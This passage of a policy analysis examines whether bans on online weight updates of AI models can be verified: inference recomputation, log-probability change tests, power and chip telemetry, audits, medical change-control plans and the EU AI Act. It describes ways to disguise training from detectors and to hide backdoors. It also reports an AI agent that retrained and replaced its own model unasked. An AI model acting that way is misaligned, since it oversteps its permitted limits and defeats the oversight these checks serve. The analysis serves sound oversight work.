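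Karvonen and colleagues tested lower precision, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not continued weight updates. Rounding to 4 bits changes nearly every weight, while an hour of learning from use may change them much less. Detecting such learning would therefore probably take more than 300 tokens, and a backdoor would be even harder to detect.

The inspector also needs the exact input behind each answer, including the system prompt and any notes that a memory feature inserted. If a model has fast weights that reset after each session, the inspector would have to rerun the session from the start. These inputs are private conversations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests running the checks on a separate, isolated server, which could be inside the company. The checks are designed to catch thieves who smuggle a model's weights out inside its answers,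 and they also flag bugs, so a company has its own reasons to run them.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the trusted server by letting a developer prove that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. But one system needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparatory computation.

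#### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction f of answers come from altered weights, and each check catches an altered answer with probability s. The chance that n random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ

If f is 1 per cent and s is 90 per cent, each check has a 0.9 per cent chance of finding the breach. A hundred checks have about a 60 per cent chance of finding it, and 500 checks have about a 99 per cent chance. At 500 tokens each, 500 answers total 250,000 tokens, which would cost a few dollars to process at commercial prices.

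False alarms add up in the same way. If an honest answer fails a check 0.1 per cent of the time, 500 checks raise at least one false alarm about 39 per cent of the time, which is far too often to accuse anyone over a single alarm. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports results at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, which would bring this down to 5 per cent. Even at the 0.1 per cent rate, the inspector could act only on three or more alarms in 500 checks, which would implicate an honest developer about 1.4 per cent of the time and still catch the breach about 88 per cent of the time.

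The result depends heavily on both f, the share of answers that come from updated weights, and s, the chance that a check notices the update. If a check notices an update only 10 per cent of the time and the developer uses it for 1 per cent of answers, true alarms will be no more frequent than false ones. If the altered weights are a personal adapter used for one answer in 10,000, 500 checks have only a 4 per cent chance of finding it, and the inspector needs about 33,000 checks to reach 95 per cent. If the developer instead updates the one model that all its customers share, f is 100 per cent and a few sensitive checks are enough.

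All of this assumes that the developer can't predict which answers the inspector will pick, or rewrite them afterwards. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer stores the underlying data, and the inspector later asks for random pieces of it and checks them against the hashes. Using the same formula and assuming a perfect check, they calculate that 3,200 requests would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a developer that misreported 0.1 per cent of its records.

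The device is still only a design, but its proposers expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, and it wouldn't directly prevent secret training inside. That gap matters less for the ban than it might seem, because a secretly updated model is useful to the developer only if customers get its answers, and those answers have to pass through the device.

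### Testing from outside

Regulators, journalists and customers can test a model without the developer's help by sending it the same prompts every day and checking whether its responses shift. Ordinary benchmarks are not sensitive enough for this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that models and their low-precision copies got nearly the same scores.

A much more sensitive test tracks the probabilities that a model gives to possible tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat the request, average the results and compare them with earlier averages. Full fine-tuning typically changes all the weights, so even a meaningless prompt can reveal it, and the test could detect a single training step on one example. Testing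 a service every hour would cost 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

Adapters are harder to detect. In one small model, a step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning. And only 23 per cent of the services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, return these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. The odds between the two tokens are exp(gap / T), where the gap is the difference in their scores and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. If an update opens a gap of 0.01, the odds become 1.01 to 1 at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 to 1 at a temperature of 0.001. At the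 lower temperature, a model that used to alternate between the two tokens now almost always gives the same one.

After a single step of fine-tuning, this test scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers found suitable prompts for up to 78 per cent of 131 commercial services. Over 23 days, 8 of the 53 services they monitored showed lasting changes. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced one Mistral model with another. The earlier test had flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services in just over four months. Two providers declined to give details when the researchers asked about changes.

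These tests show that something changed but not what, since new chips, a software fix or a different system prompt can all trigger them. They become much more useful if developers have to publish a register of releases, because the regulator then has reason to question any unlisted change. For a product that changes as often as Composer, the tests would add little, because almost any change they detected would have happened close to a listed release.

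A dishonest provider could also recognise specially built test prompts and send them to the original model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. And an inspector's account never receives another customer's adapter. Outside tests therefore suit a model that everyone shares but are close to useless for personalised ones.

### Looking for training in the hardware

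Another approach is to look for signs of training instead of examining the model's answers. Inference needs only a forward pass through the network. Training adds a backward pass to compute the gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then a weight update. Large training clusters also alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their electricity use fluctuates at the same rate.

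Three studies looked for these signs at different distances from the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, including power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on the electricity supply to a whole building.

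| Sensor | Without disguise | Hardest disguise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.2% accuracy, with 3% false positives | 43–87% accuracy | The owner must be unable to fake the readings |
| Probe on one chip's cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 97% accuracy | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Inspectors need access to the machines |
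| Meter for the building (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least 96% of training detected in five-minute windows | As few as 27% of windows, but at least 87% of runs within a day | Simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off |

Disguising a big training run takes a lot of extra time and computation. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, and the one that best hid training from the building's meter needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result in small-scale training. But a company that updates an adapter for a few minutes a day could easily double the computation it uses for those updates. Both chip-level detection methods had the most trouble with small adapter updates scattered among ordinary inference, which was also the case closest to online learning. Evaders chose that pattern to hide their training,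 but a product that learns from its customers would produce something like it anyway.

#### Why reinforcement learning blurs the signal

Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, the developer's software scores them, and a gradient step then changes the weights. Generating the attempts takes most of the running time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), and often runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers (Gholipour et al., 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*).

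When a product learns from use, its answers to customers replace the attempts a model would otherwise generate for training. The company has to produce those answers anyway, so the only extra computation is the gradient step. If a cluster serves customers for five hours and then spends six minutes on an update, training takes up about 2 per cent of its time. A detector that caught every update but wrongly flagged 3 per cent of other work would raise about three false alarms for every two true ones.

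The developer could also do the update on a separate training cluster. This is legal, because the draft rules restrict only when the updated model may go into service, and a power meter can't show when that happens. Workload detection can at most confirm that no training takes place in a building declared as serving customers. Even that may not remain possible, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two converge.

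### Records and staff

Nobody can tell from a set of weights whether they were trained on last week's conversations or on examples that staff wrote by hand. An auditor therefore needs the training data with their sources and dates, the evaluation report, the name of the person who approved the release, and a record of when the weights with each hash went into service. The outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord of September 2026 would be well suited to this work.

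An auditor can test some of these records by repeating part of the training. Running the same code on the old checkpoint and the declared data should produce nearly the same new checkpoint, but it won't if the developer secretly added customers' conversations. Repeating the training of an adapter would take little compute. However, the developer might declare the conversations but label them as hand-written, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting data designed to fool such reruns as an unsolved problem.

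An inspector could also pose as a customer, tell the assistant some distinctive invented facts and test whether a later version can repeat them. If it can do so within 30 days with memory features off, the developer has probably broken the delay rule. Failure to repeat them doesn't prove compliance, since a model can learn from a conversation without being able to repeat it.

Staff are the other source. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes and interviews as fairly simple and close to ready, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If 20 people know about it and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports it is 64 per cent. If only three people know, it is 14 per cent. Real colleagues influence one another, so these numbers are only a guide, but a report is probably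 less likely when fewer people know. This is a problem because an automated pipeline that retrains an adapter every night may need only a few people, whereas a secret training run for a new flagship model involves many.

### Which rules can be checked, and where

| Setting | Freeze | Gate | 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative company | Yes | Yes | Yes, from its own records |
| Company under audit | Mostly, for shared models | Mostly, if it covers every change to the weights | Only through records and staff |
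| Rival state | Not yet | Not yet | No |
| Open weights on private machines | No | No | No |

A cooperative company mainly has to guard against its own mistakes. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded one model's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16 per cent of its requests at their peak. Such a company can hash what it loads, attest its servers and continuously recompute a sample of answers. It can also keep dated records of its training data, which makes even the delay easy to check.

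#### A company under audit

A company under audit may want to cheat, but the law can give inspectors access to its weights, logs and buildings. I expect the most from combining a public register of releases, hourly external tests, and recomputation of answers that the inspector picks at random. Together, these make it risky to serve everyone an unregistered model, but they are less effective against adapters that each serve a few customers.

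The freeze is the easiest of the three to check, since the inspector only has to match the model in service to a numbered version, but it does the least to slow rapid retraining. The gate also requires a test report and a signature for each version, which an auditor can read. The gate's weak point is the phrase "data from use", because a developer can claim that a change came from somewhere else.

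A drafter could avoid that argument by requiring an evaluation of every changed checkpoint, regardless of the data used to change it. The gate would then be almost as easy to check as the freeze. But same-day repairs with hand-written examples would also need an evaluation, so developers would have to rely more on the emergency exception. No similar change would make the delay easier to check, because it depends entirely on dates that the developer records.

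#### A rival state

When one state inspects another, the inspector can't assume access to anything. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined attacker. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Serving a popular model is on that scale, but updating its weights may not be.

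Recomputing answers would need a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "a tall order". Harack (2025) is more hopeful, arguing in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now could make future agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Inspectors would start by determining whether chips were being used for training or inference, and would at first have continuing physical access to them. Even a treaty this strict would be poorly suited to online updates. By the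 rough estimate used earlier for a model of Composer's size, a five-hour cycle of learning takes about 10²¹ operations, a tenth of the monitoring threshold. Inspectors would have to add together about ten cycles, or two days of updates, to reach that threshold.

If states ever agreed to such a rule, the freeze would be the most realistic starting point, because comparing a deployed model with a declared file is a narrower task than tracing its training data. The delay looks hopeless to verify, since a government that wanted to cheat could backdate the records.

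#### Open weights

Companies that host open-weight models for the public are easier to check than most, because anyone can download the original model and compare it with the hosted version. Karvonen and colleagues did this for several hosts of a Llama model. Of the 37 suspected changes that the outside tests found, 34 involved open-weight models.

Compliance is harder to check on private machines because a hobbyist's computer has no public interface to test, no auditor and often no logs. Training an adapter also needs far less hardware than a treaty could track. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for groups of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owner may not know that the weights have changed. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that an AI agent had retrained and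 replaced its own open-weight model without being asked to. Checking private machines would require the home monitoring that the exemption for individuals is meant to avoid. If a privately updated model did harm, a court could still hold someone responsible, provided the owner had kept a copy of the model.

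## Rules that allow updates under conditions

A regulator can restrict online updates without banning them. Medicine, aviation and weapons policy all have rules for machines that could learn in service, and most of these rules allow some changes under conditions.

### Medical software

In its 2019 *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, divided medical AI into two kinds. A "locked" algorithm doesn't learn during use. Its manufacturer retrains it at intervals, then manually verifies and validates the new version. An "adaptive" algorithm learns from new patients without anyone modifying it. For example, a program that reads mammograms might become more confident about which lesions are cancerous. The devices the FDA had authorised by then were generally locked, so medical AI was already subject to something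 close to the gate, the draft rule that requires an evaluation and a release decision.

The FDA didn't ban adaptive algorithms. In December 2022 Congress let it approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective.

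#### How a change control plan works

In a webinar on the rules, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials describe three parts:

1. A description of the modifications lists each planned change. It states whether the change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether it will reach every device or only some.
2. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
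3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the update followed the protocol and met its pass marks. If so, the manufacturer records the change and releases the update. Otherwise, it probably needs a new authorisation.

The officials' example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. Retraining makes processing 20 per cent faster at the same accuracy, so the manufacturer can release the update. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't cover doses, so this change needs a new application.

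The revised draft of the ban left "evaluated" undefined. A plan defines it by fixing the tests before anyone trains the update. The plan's third part also addresses one cause of OpenAI's sycophantic update, in which several changes looked good separately but went wrong together. Even with a plan, OpenAI would have missed the sycophancy if nobody had listed it as a risk.

The impact assessment compares each modified version with the original device, rather than with the version before it. This matters when updates are frequent. Suppose a coding model's refusal rate falls by 0.01 percentage points with each update, too little for a test to detect. At Composer's rate of about 1,750 updates a year, it would fall by 17.5 points in a year, while each version looked as safe as the one before. A comparison with the original would reveal the loss within months.

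In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to make this comparison for a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The first version of the model caught 72.3 per cent of cases, and a later one caught 70.2 per cent. The later result was above the hard minimum of 66 per cent but more than 1.5 points below the first, so the software sent that version to clinicians for review.

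The software also checks the model already in use. In one simulated round, the new version passed its tests while the old one failed on a batch of altered patient data. Afdideh and colleagues treat that combination as a reason to release the update sooner. A rule based only on the risk of updating would not account for the risk of keeping the current model.

#### From plans to practice

Manufacturers have updated devices under such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. Fibresolve was a locked device before the update, and the plan allowed the company to replace one tested version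 with another.

The FDA's guidance also covers devices that learn continuously. Officials suggest that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. But Afdideh and colleagues report that devices on the market in 2026 are still generally locked.

Few AI medical devices have predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. Both counts could be right only if about two thirds of the plans from those three years came in 2024. This is possible but odd, so the studies may have counted differently.

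Dabek and colleagues, quoted in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), blame the low use of these plans on "unidentified barriers". One likely barrier is that a manufacturer can't add a plan to an existing device without a new application. Officials also want plans to contain only a few specific changes, so a company that doesn't yet know what it will want to improve gains little from one.

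Locking devices hasn't stopped the field from growing. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts 335 authorisations in 2025, up from 18 in 2016. This is some evidence that a freeze wouldn't cripple an industry, but it doesn't show how much better the devices would be if they could keep learning.

The FDA is also poorly placed to notice a device that slowly gets worse. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports of harm or malfunction involving AI devices, which found the reporting system inadequate because gradual deterioration isn't a reportable event. A chatbot regulator that relied on incident reports would have the same problem detecting refusals that weaken slowly.

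### China, aviation and weapons

China's medical-device regulator set a stricter rule in its 2022 guidance on AI. A manufacturer may build a self-learning function into a device but must switch it off or keep it out of patient care. Learning can therefore continue for research, while patients get changes only through ordinary software updates. This rule is close to the gate, and it shows that a major regulator found such a restriction practical for narrow products.

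The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has put off setting rules for online learning. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that learn before approval and stay frozen afterwards. A company that wants to fly a system with changing weights therefore has no standard to meet, which discourages it almost as much as a ban would. The agency can extend its guidance later without repealing a law.

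The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires a weapon to be retested if machine learning changes how it operates. The tests must confirm that the weapon still works as intended and has kept its safety features. This is the closest rule to the proposed ban in a field where mistakes kill people, and it has the same practical difficulty, because a weapon that learned continuously would need constant retesting.

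China's 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons goes further, but only for an extreme kind of weapon. It describes unacceptable weapons by five features: they are lethal, act without any human control, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five to count as unacceptable, one that evolves but can be switched off would not count. The paper is a negotiating position, so nobody has had to apply it.

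### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly allows high-risk systems to keep learning after they are put into service. Article 15(4) requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. OpenAI's goblins spread through a loop of this kind, although ChatGPT isn't generally a high-risk system under the Act.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the law before sale. But a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles an American change control plan, with much less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how precisely a developer has to define the planned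 changes. A developer could try to write "the model will improve with use" and then claim that any later change was planned.

The exception has had little testing in practice. The high-risk duties were originally not due to apply to medical devices until August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate rules. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a developer's later training of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so an update doesn't restart the process. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

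Learning from use would fit this test badly. By the rough figures used earlier for a model of Composer's size, the original training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and each five-hour update takes about 10²¹. A single update is far below a third of the original training, but about 1,000 updates, made over seven months, would together reach it. The company's responsibilities would then depend on whether a regulator added up the updates, and the model's behaviour could have changed long before the total reached a third.

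### Narrow tasks and general models

Most of these regimes started with a freeze, and in medicine it has lasted in practice for as long as AI devices have existed. The US and Europe then added exceptions for planned changes, which let manufacturers update a device sooner without letting the device learn freely. A ban on online weight updates would probably gain exceptions too. Drafters might as well design the exception at the start, since companies will ask for one as soon as a safe method of updating looks plausible.

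The medical rules depend on a narrow task with measurable errors. A device that detects lung disease has one intended use, and doctors can eventually establish whether each patient had the disease. A chatbot may help with anything from taxes to grief, and experts may disagree about what a good answer would have been. FDA officials say that their guidance covers generative AI but contains no specific recommendations for it.

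Pacchiardi and colleagues also reject the comparison with traditional online learning, in which a system learns one well-defined task at a time and evaluators can test it thoroughly after every step. With a general model, evaluators would have to test many tasks as well as many versions.

Some parts of the medical approach still apply to general models. A developer can write down the tests and pass marks before training, compare each update with a fixed version, and keep that version ready to restore. None of this requires a single measure of quality. But a general model could pass every planned test and still behave badly in a way the tests didn't cover. This is much less likely for a device that only reads scans.

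### Limiting what an update can change

Some proposals for general models try to keep every update within safe limits, so that nobody has to repeat the whole evaluation.

#### Drift bounds

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and to be evaluated again if it exceeds that distance. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure.

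Distance between weights is a poor way to limit updates. Fine-tuning with an adapter can weaken a model's refusals while training less than 1 per cent of the weights, and a much larger change might teach the model only new film titles. Differences in behaviour are more relevant, but an average can hide them. Suppose a backdoor completely changes the answers to one prompt in 100,000. The average change across all prompts is then 0.001 per cent, which would fall within any practical limit.

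A developer could monitor the incoming data instead. Afdideh and colleagues tested a detector that compares new patients' records with earlier ones. With batches of at least 500 patients, it flagged data from a second hospital every time and raised no false alarms on data from the first. Such a detector could warn a developer that a product has reached a new kind of user. It wouldn't show what the model learned from those users, and Afdideh and colleagues note that it can't detect when the same symptoms start to mean something different.

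The initiative's other idea is to look inside the model. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, a developer could check those features after each batch of updates. This would be quicker than testing thousands of prompts and might give an earlier warning. The initiative compares it to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine modifies itself.

Such a check could fail if it tested only whether a model internally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. All the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues studied still made that distinction, including those that no longer refused harmful requests, so all of them would have passed. The monitor would have to follow the whole path from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, and the initiative concedes that there are no mature methods for tracking such structures as a model learns.

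#### A stable part and a learning part

Compartmentalisation, another of the initiative's suggestions, would divide a model into a stable part that holds its safety behaviour and a part that learns. The stable part could keep its original hash, so an inspector could easily confirm that it had not changed.

Freezing the safety weights doesn't guarantee safe behavior, because the frozen and updated weights both contribute to each answer. An ordinary adapter can override the base model's refusals without changing the base model. A separate filter that never learns is easier to defend, because the learning model can't alter it. It would catch toxic language or a recipe for a known poison. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect such filters to miss new abilities and tendencies that develop as the model learns, or to catch them too late.

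Restricting the direction of updates, as Guo, Wu and Yiu did, looks more promising, but an experiment can't guarantee what effect the next batch of data will have.

#### Provably safe updates

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to guarantee that a model meets a chosen requirement after an update. Before training, the method calculates a region of weights in which the model is certain to meet the requirement. The developer can then train on any data, and if the new weights fall outside the region, the method moves them back into it.

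For example, the network with a single weight has a weight of 0.5, so it correctly answers 0.5 to an input of 1. Suppose this answer must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. The safe region is then every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Training on the new example, in which an input of 2 should give 3, pushes the weight to 0.9 in one step, and the method moves it back to 0.6. The old answer is still acceptable, but the answer to the new example rises only from 1 to 1.2. Its squared error falls from 4 to 3.24, compared with 1.44 without the restriction.

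The guarantee holds whatever the training data contain, so even an attacker who wrote every example could not push the model below the required score. Filters and regression tests do not provide this guarantee.

For a real network, the region is a box with an allowed range for each weight. The researchers calculate the worst result that any combination of weights in the box could give, which takes at most four times as much computing as running the network once. They make the box as large as they can while keeping the worst result acceptable. On collections of small images, the method preserved earlier skills about as well as established methods that offer no guarantee. It also worked on classifiers of hate speech and product reviews that used language models to represent the text.

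Its guarantees weaken as networks get deeper. Suppose a signal passes through ten layers, each of which multiplies it by a weight, and each weight may move by 10 per cent. The output could then be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.59 times its original size. To keep it within 10 per cent, each weight could move by only about 1 per cent. Large language models have far more layers, and the calculation also overestimates the true range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up almost frozen. In one test on an 18-layer network, they trained only the last layer after the first task.

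The proof also covers only the requirement that somebody wrote down, on inputs like the ones in the sample. A finite sample adds uncertainty of its own. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives a margin of

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of test examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With β at 5 per cent, 1,000 examples give a margin of 3.9 percentage points. A margin of 1 point needs about 15,000 examples, and a margin of 0.1 points needs 1.5 million. A hospital device might need this for two or three measures, while a general model would need it for every behaviour that matters.

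These requirements are easier to meet with automated tests. At 500 tokens per answer, 15,000 tests come to 7.5 million tokens, far fewer than the billions that Cursor already processes for each update. It is harder to find 15,000 prompts that resemble what attackers and vulnerable users will type.

### Studying how a model changes

Update logs are the least demanding of the initiative's proposals. The developer would record what the model learned from use, so that investigators could later reconstruct how its behaviour changed. Such logs would have helped OpenAI when it was looking for the source of the goblins. But a log records the training data, which doesn't always show what the model learned. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, lists of numbers taught a model to answer one user in German. Conversation logs would also hold a lot of private information for as long as investigators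 might need it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study a system's whole course of development, which they call its trajectory. Before release, the evaluators would put many copies of the learning system in an isolated test environment and let each go through months of simulated use. Some copies would go through scripted interactions, including attacks, some would talk to simulated users who react to their answers, and some would choose their own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning and test each copy's abilities and tendencies.

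The developer of CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, might simulate 300 workplaces, including some security firms whose staff often push back on refusals. If refusals weakened in most of the security firms and nowhere else, the developer would know which customers to watch. The results would also help train a monitor to forecast how a deployed copy would change, so the developer could step in early.

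This approach has an important advantage over the ban because it covers learning through stored memory as well as through weights. It also includes checks for the slow changes that incident reports miss.

Its inventors raise two objections themselves. One is mathematical chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, which is why forecasters can't predict the weather a month ahead. If the gap between a real system and its simulated copy doubles with every session, a gap of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only another ten sessions.

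The other objection is that a system may settle into one of several patterns of behaviour, depending on its early experience. Even if every copy in the sandbox settles into a harmless pattern, a harmful one may still exist. Suppose one customer in 1,000 would lead the system into it. A sandbox with 300 simulated customers would have a 74 per cent chance of missing it, but a product with a million customers would produce about 1,000 cases. Attackers increase the risk because they look for the rare interactions that lead to harmful behaviour.

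Developers could choose learning methods that are easier to predict, such as contractive update rules, which shrink differences between copies over time. Under one such rule, the running average used earlier to illustrate poisoning, two copies that start one unit apart and receive the same data are 0.99 units apart after one step and about 0.05 after 300. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest stopping a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and adding circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track the system. Nobody has shown that a useful general assistant can learn under these restrictions.

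Their proposal is therefore more a research programme than a rule that a legislature could pass now. A regulator could still require companies to run such tests on existing memory features, and would learn something about the objections from the results.

### Matching scrutiny to the update or the company

#### Oversight by type of update

A regulator with limited staff might examine only the updates most likely to cause trouble. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an OECD.AI article based on research by the policy group The Future Society, describes 143 updates that five AI companies announced between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1 per cent could increase systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to society. Only 4.8 per cent, or about seven updates, focused on safety and security.

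They propose a full risk assessment for updates that add abilities or features or bring a model to new platforms. Minor improvements would get a lighter check or none, and regulators would encourage safety fixes. If all of the 61.1 per cent had needed a full assessment, the five companies would have faced about 87 in 16 months, a heavy but feasible workload of roughly one per company per month.

The figure of 61.1 per cent includes anything that spread a model more widely, such as the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones, so it doesn't show that most updates made models dangerous. An app launch changes no weights, so the proposed ban would not apply to it, but scaled oversight would. The researchers classified updates from announcements, which describe what a company meant to change.

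The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on intentions. OpenAI intended its sycophantic update to be a modest improvement, and training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. An update's type is supposed to determine which tests it gets, but the type is often clear only after those tests. The researchers acknowledge that defining and measuring changes correctly is difficult. Running a short test of refusals and flattery on every update, whatever its label, and fully assessing any that fail would reduce the problem.

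#### Regular inspections

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel thinks that rules tied to a model's release will soon be out of date. If a company updates its main model every day with lessons from millions of sessions, no distinct moment separates training from deployment. If the government wants safety evaluations at all, he would rather it carry out monthly or quarterly risk inspections. He also thinks it unwise to write any safety regime into law while the technology is changing so quickly.

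His point about timing is a better argument for flexible rules than for having no approval step. A law can create a release moment by requiring one. For example, drug companies are able to change a recipe on any day, but regulators make them stop for approval.

Inspections are better suited to problems that build up slowly than to short failures. The goblin problem lasted at least five months, so a quarterly inspection would have fallen within that period, although the inspector would still have had to know what to look for. OpenAI's sycophantic update lasted about five days, so a quarterly inspection on a random date would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of catching it in service. A company that releases a new version every five hours would release about 440 between quarterly inspections, and inspectors would have to rely on saved checkpoints and logs for nearly all of them.

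Inspectors could look at far more than weights, including memory stores, internal agents and how a company responds to staff warnings. Goemans and colleagues favour regulating whole companies as well as models, partly because pre-release tests can't anticipate everything users will do. They also see monitoring after release as a possible answer to continual learning, but warn that much depends on how companies end up doing it. Six American companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors, who could become such inspectors. The accord is voluntary, so without a law the auditors' access would depend on the companies they audit.

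### What waiting costs a company

Patel expects learning from deployment to become a major advantage. The company with the best model would attract the most work, learn from it and move further ahead. He cites the Mythos model, which Anthropic used internally from February and released to the public in June. Once models learn mainly from use, a four-month delay like that would mean lost experience, so companies would feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner.

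If he is right, a ban would hurt a company whose foreign rivals could ignore it. It would do less harm among companies under the same law, because all of them would wait. Companies would also feel a little less pressure to release early, since a model in service couldn't start improving at once. The revised draft's 14-day limit on the age of training data is much shorter than the four months that Anthropic waited anyway.

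Customers might gain from a ban in one respect. Patel compares changing AI providers, once a model has learned a company's business, to dismissing an experienced employee and training a replacement. Providers could then charge high prices. If the learning is in notes that people can read, a customer has a better chance of taking it to a new provider. But Patel doubts that notes can replace learning in the weights. He imagines a series of beginners who each try the saxophone once and leave written advice for the next. No amount of advice would let a later beginner play well at the first attempt.

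Small customers would probably lose less from a ban than large ones. Patel estimates that serving one person's own fully updated weights could be more than 100 times less efficient than serving a shared model, because a server is efficient only when it handles thousands of conversations at once. Most individuals would therefore depend on shared models, adapters or notes even without a ban, whereas large companies generate enough traffic to justify their own model.

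### Comparing the options

No study has tested these rules against one another, so the ratings in the table are judgements. The second column lists the harm that each option reduces most, out of those the ban is meant to prevent.

| Option | Harms it reduces most | Main gap | Ease of checking | Speed of repair | Competitive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with a gate | Untested changes; large losses of refusals | Hidden backdoors; learning through memory | Fairly easy for shared models | Slow if the repair needs data from use | High if online learning becomes valuable |
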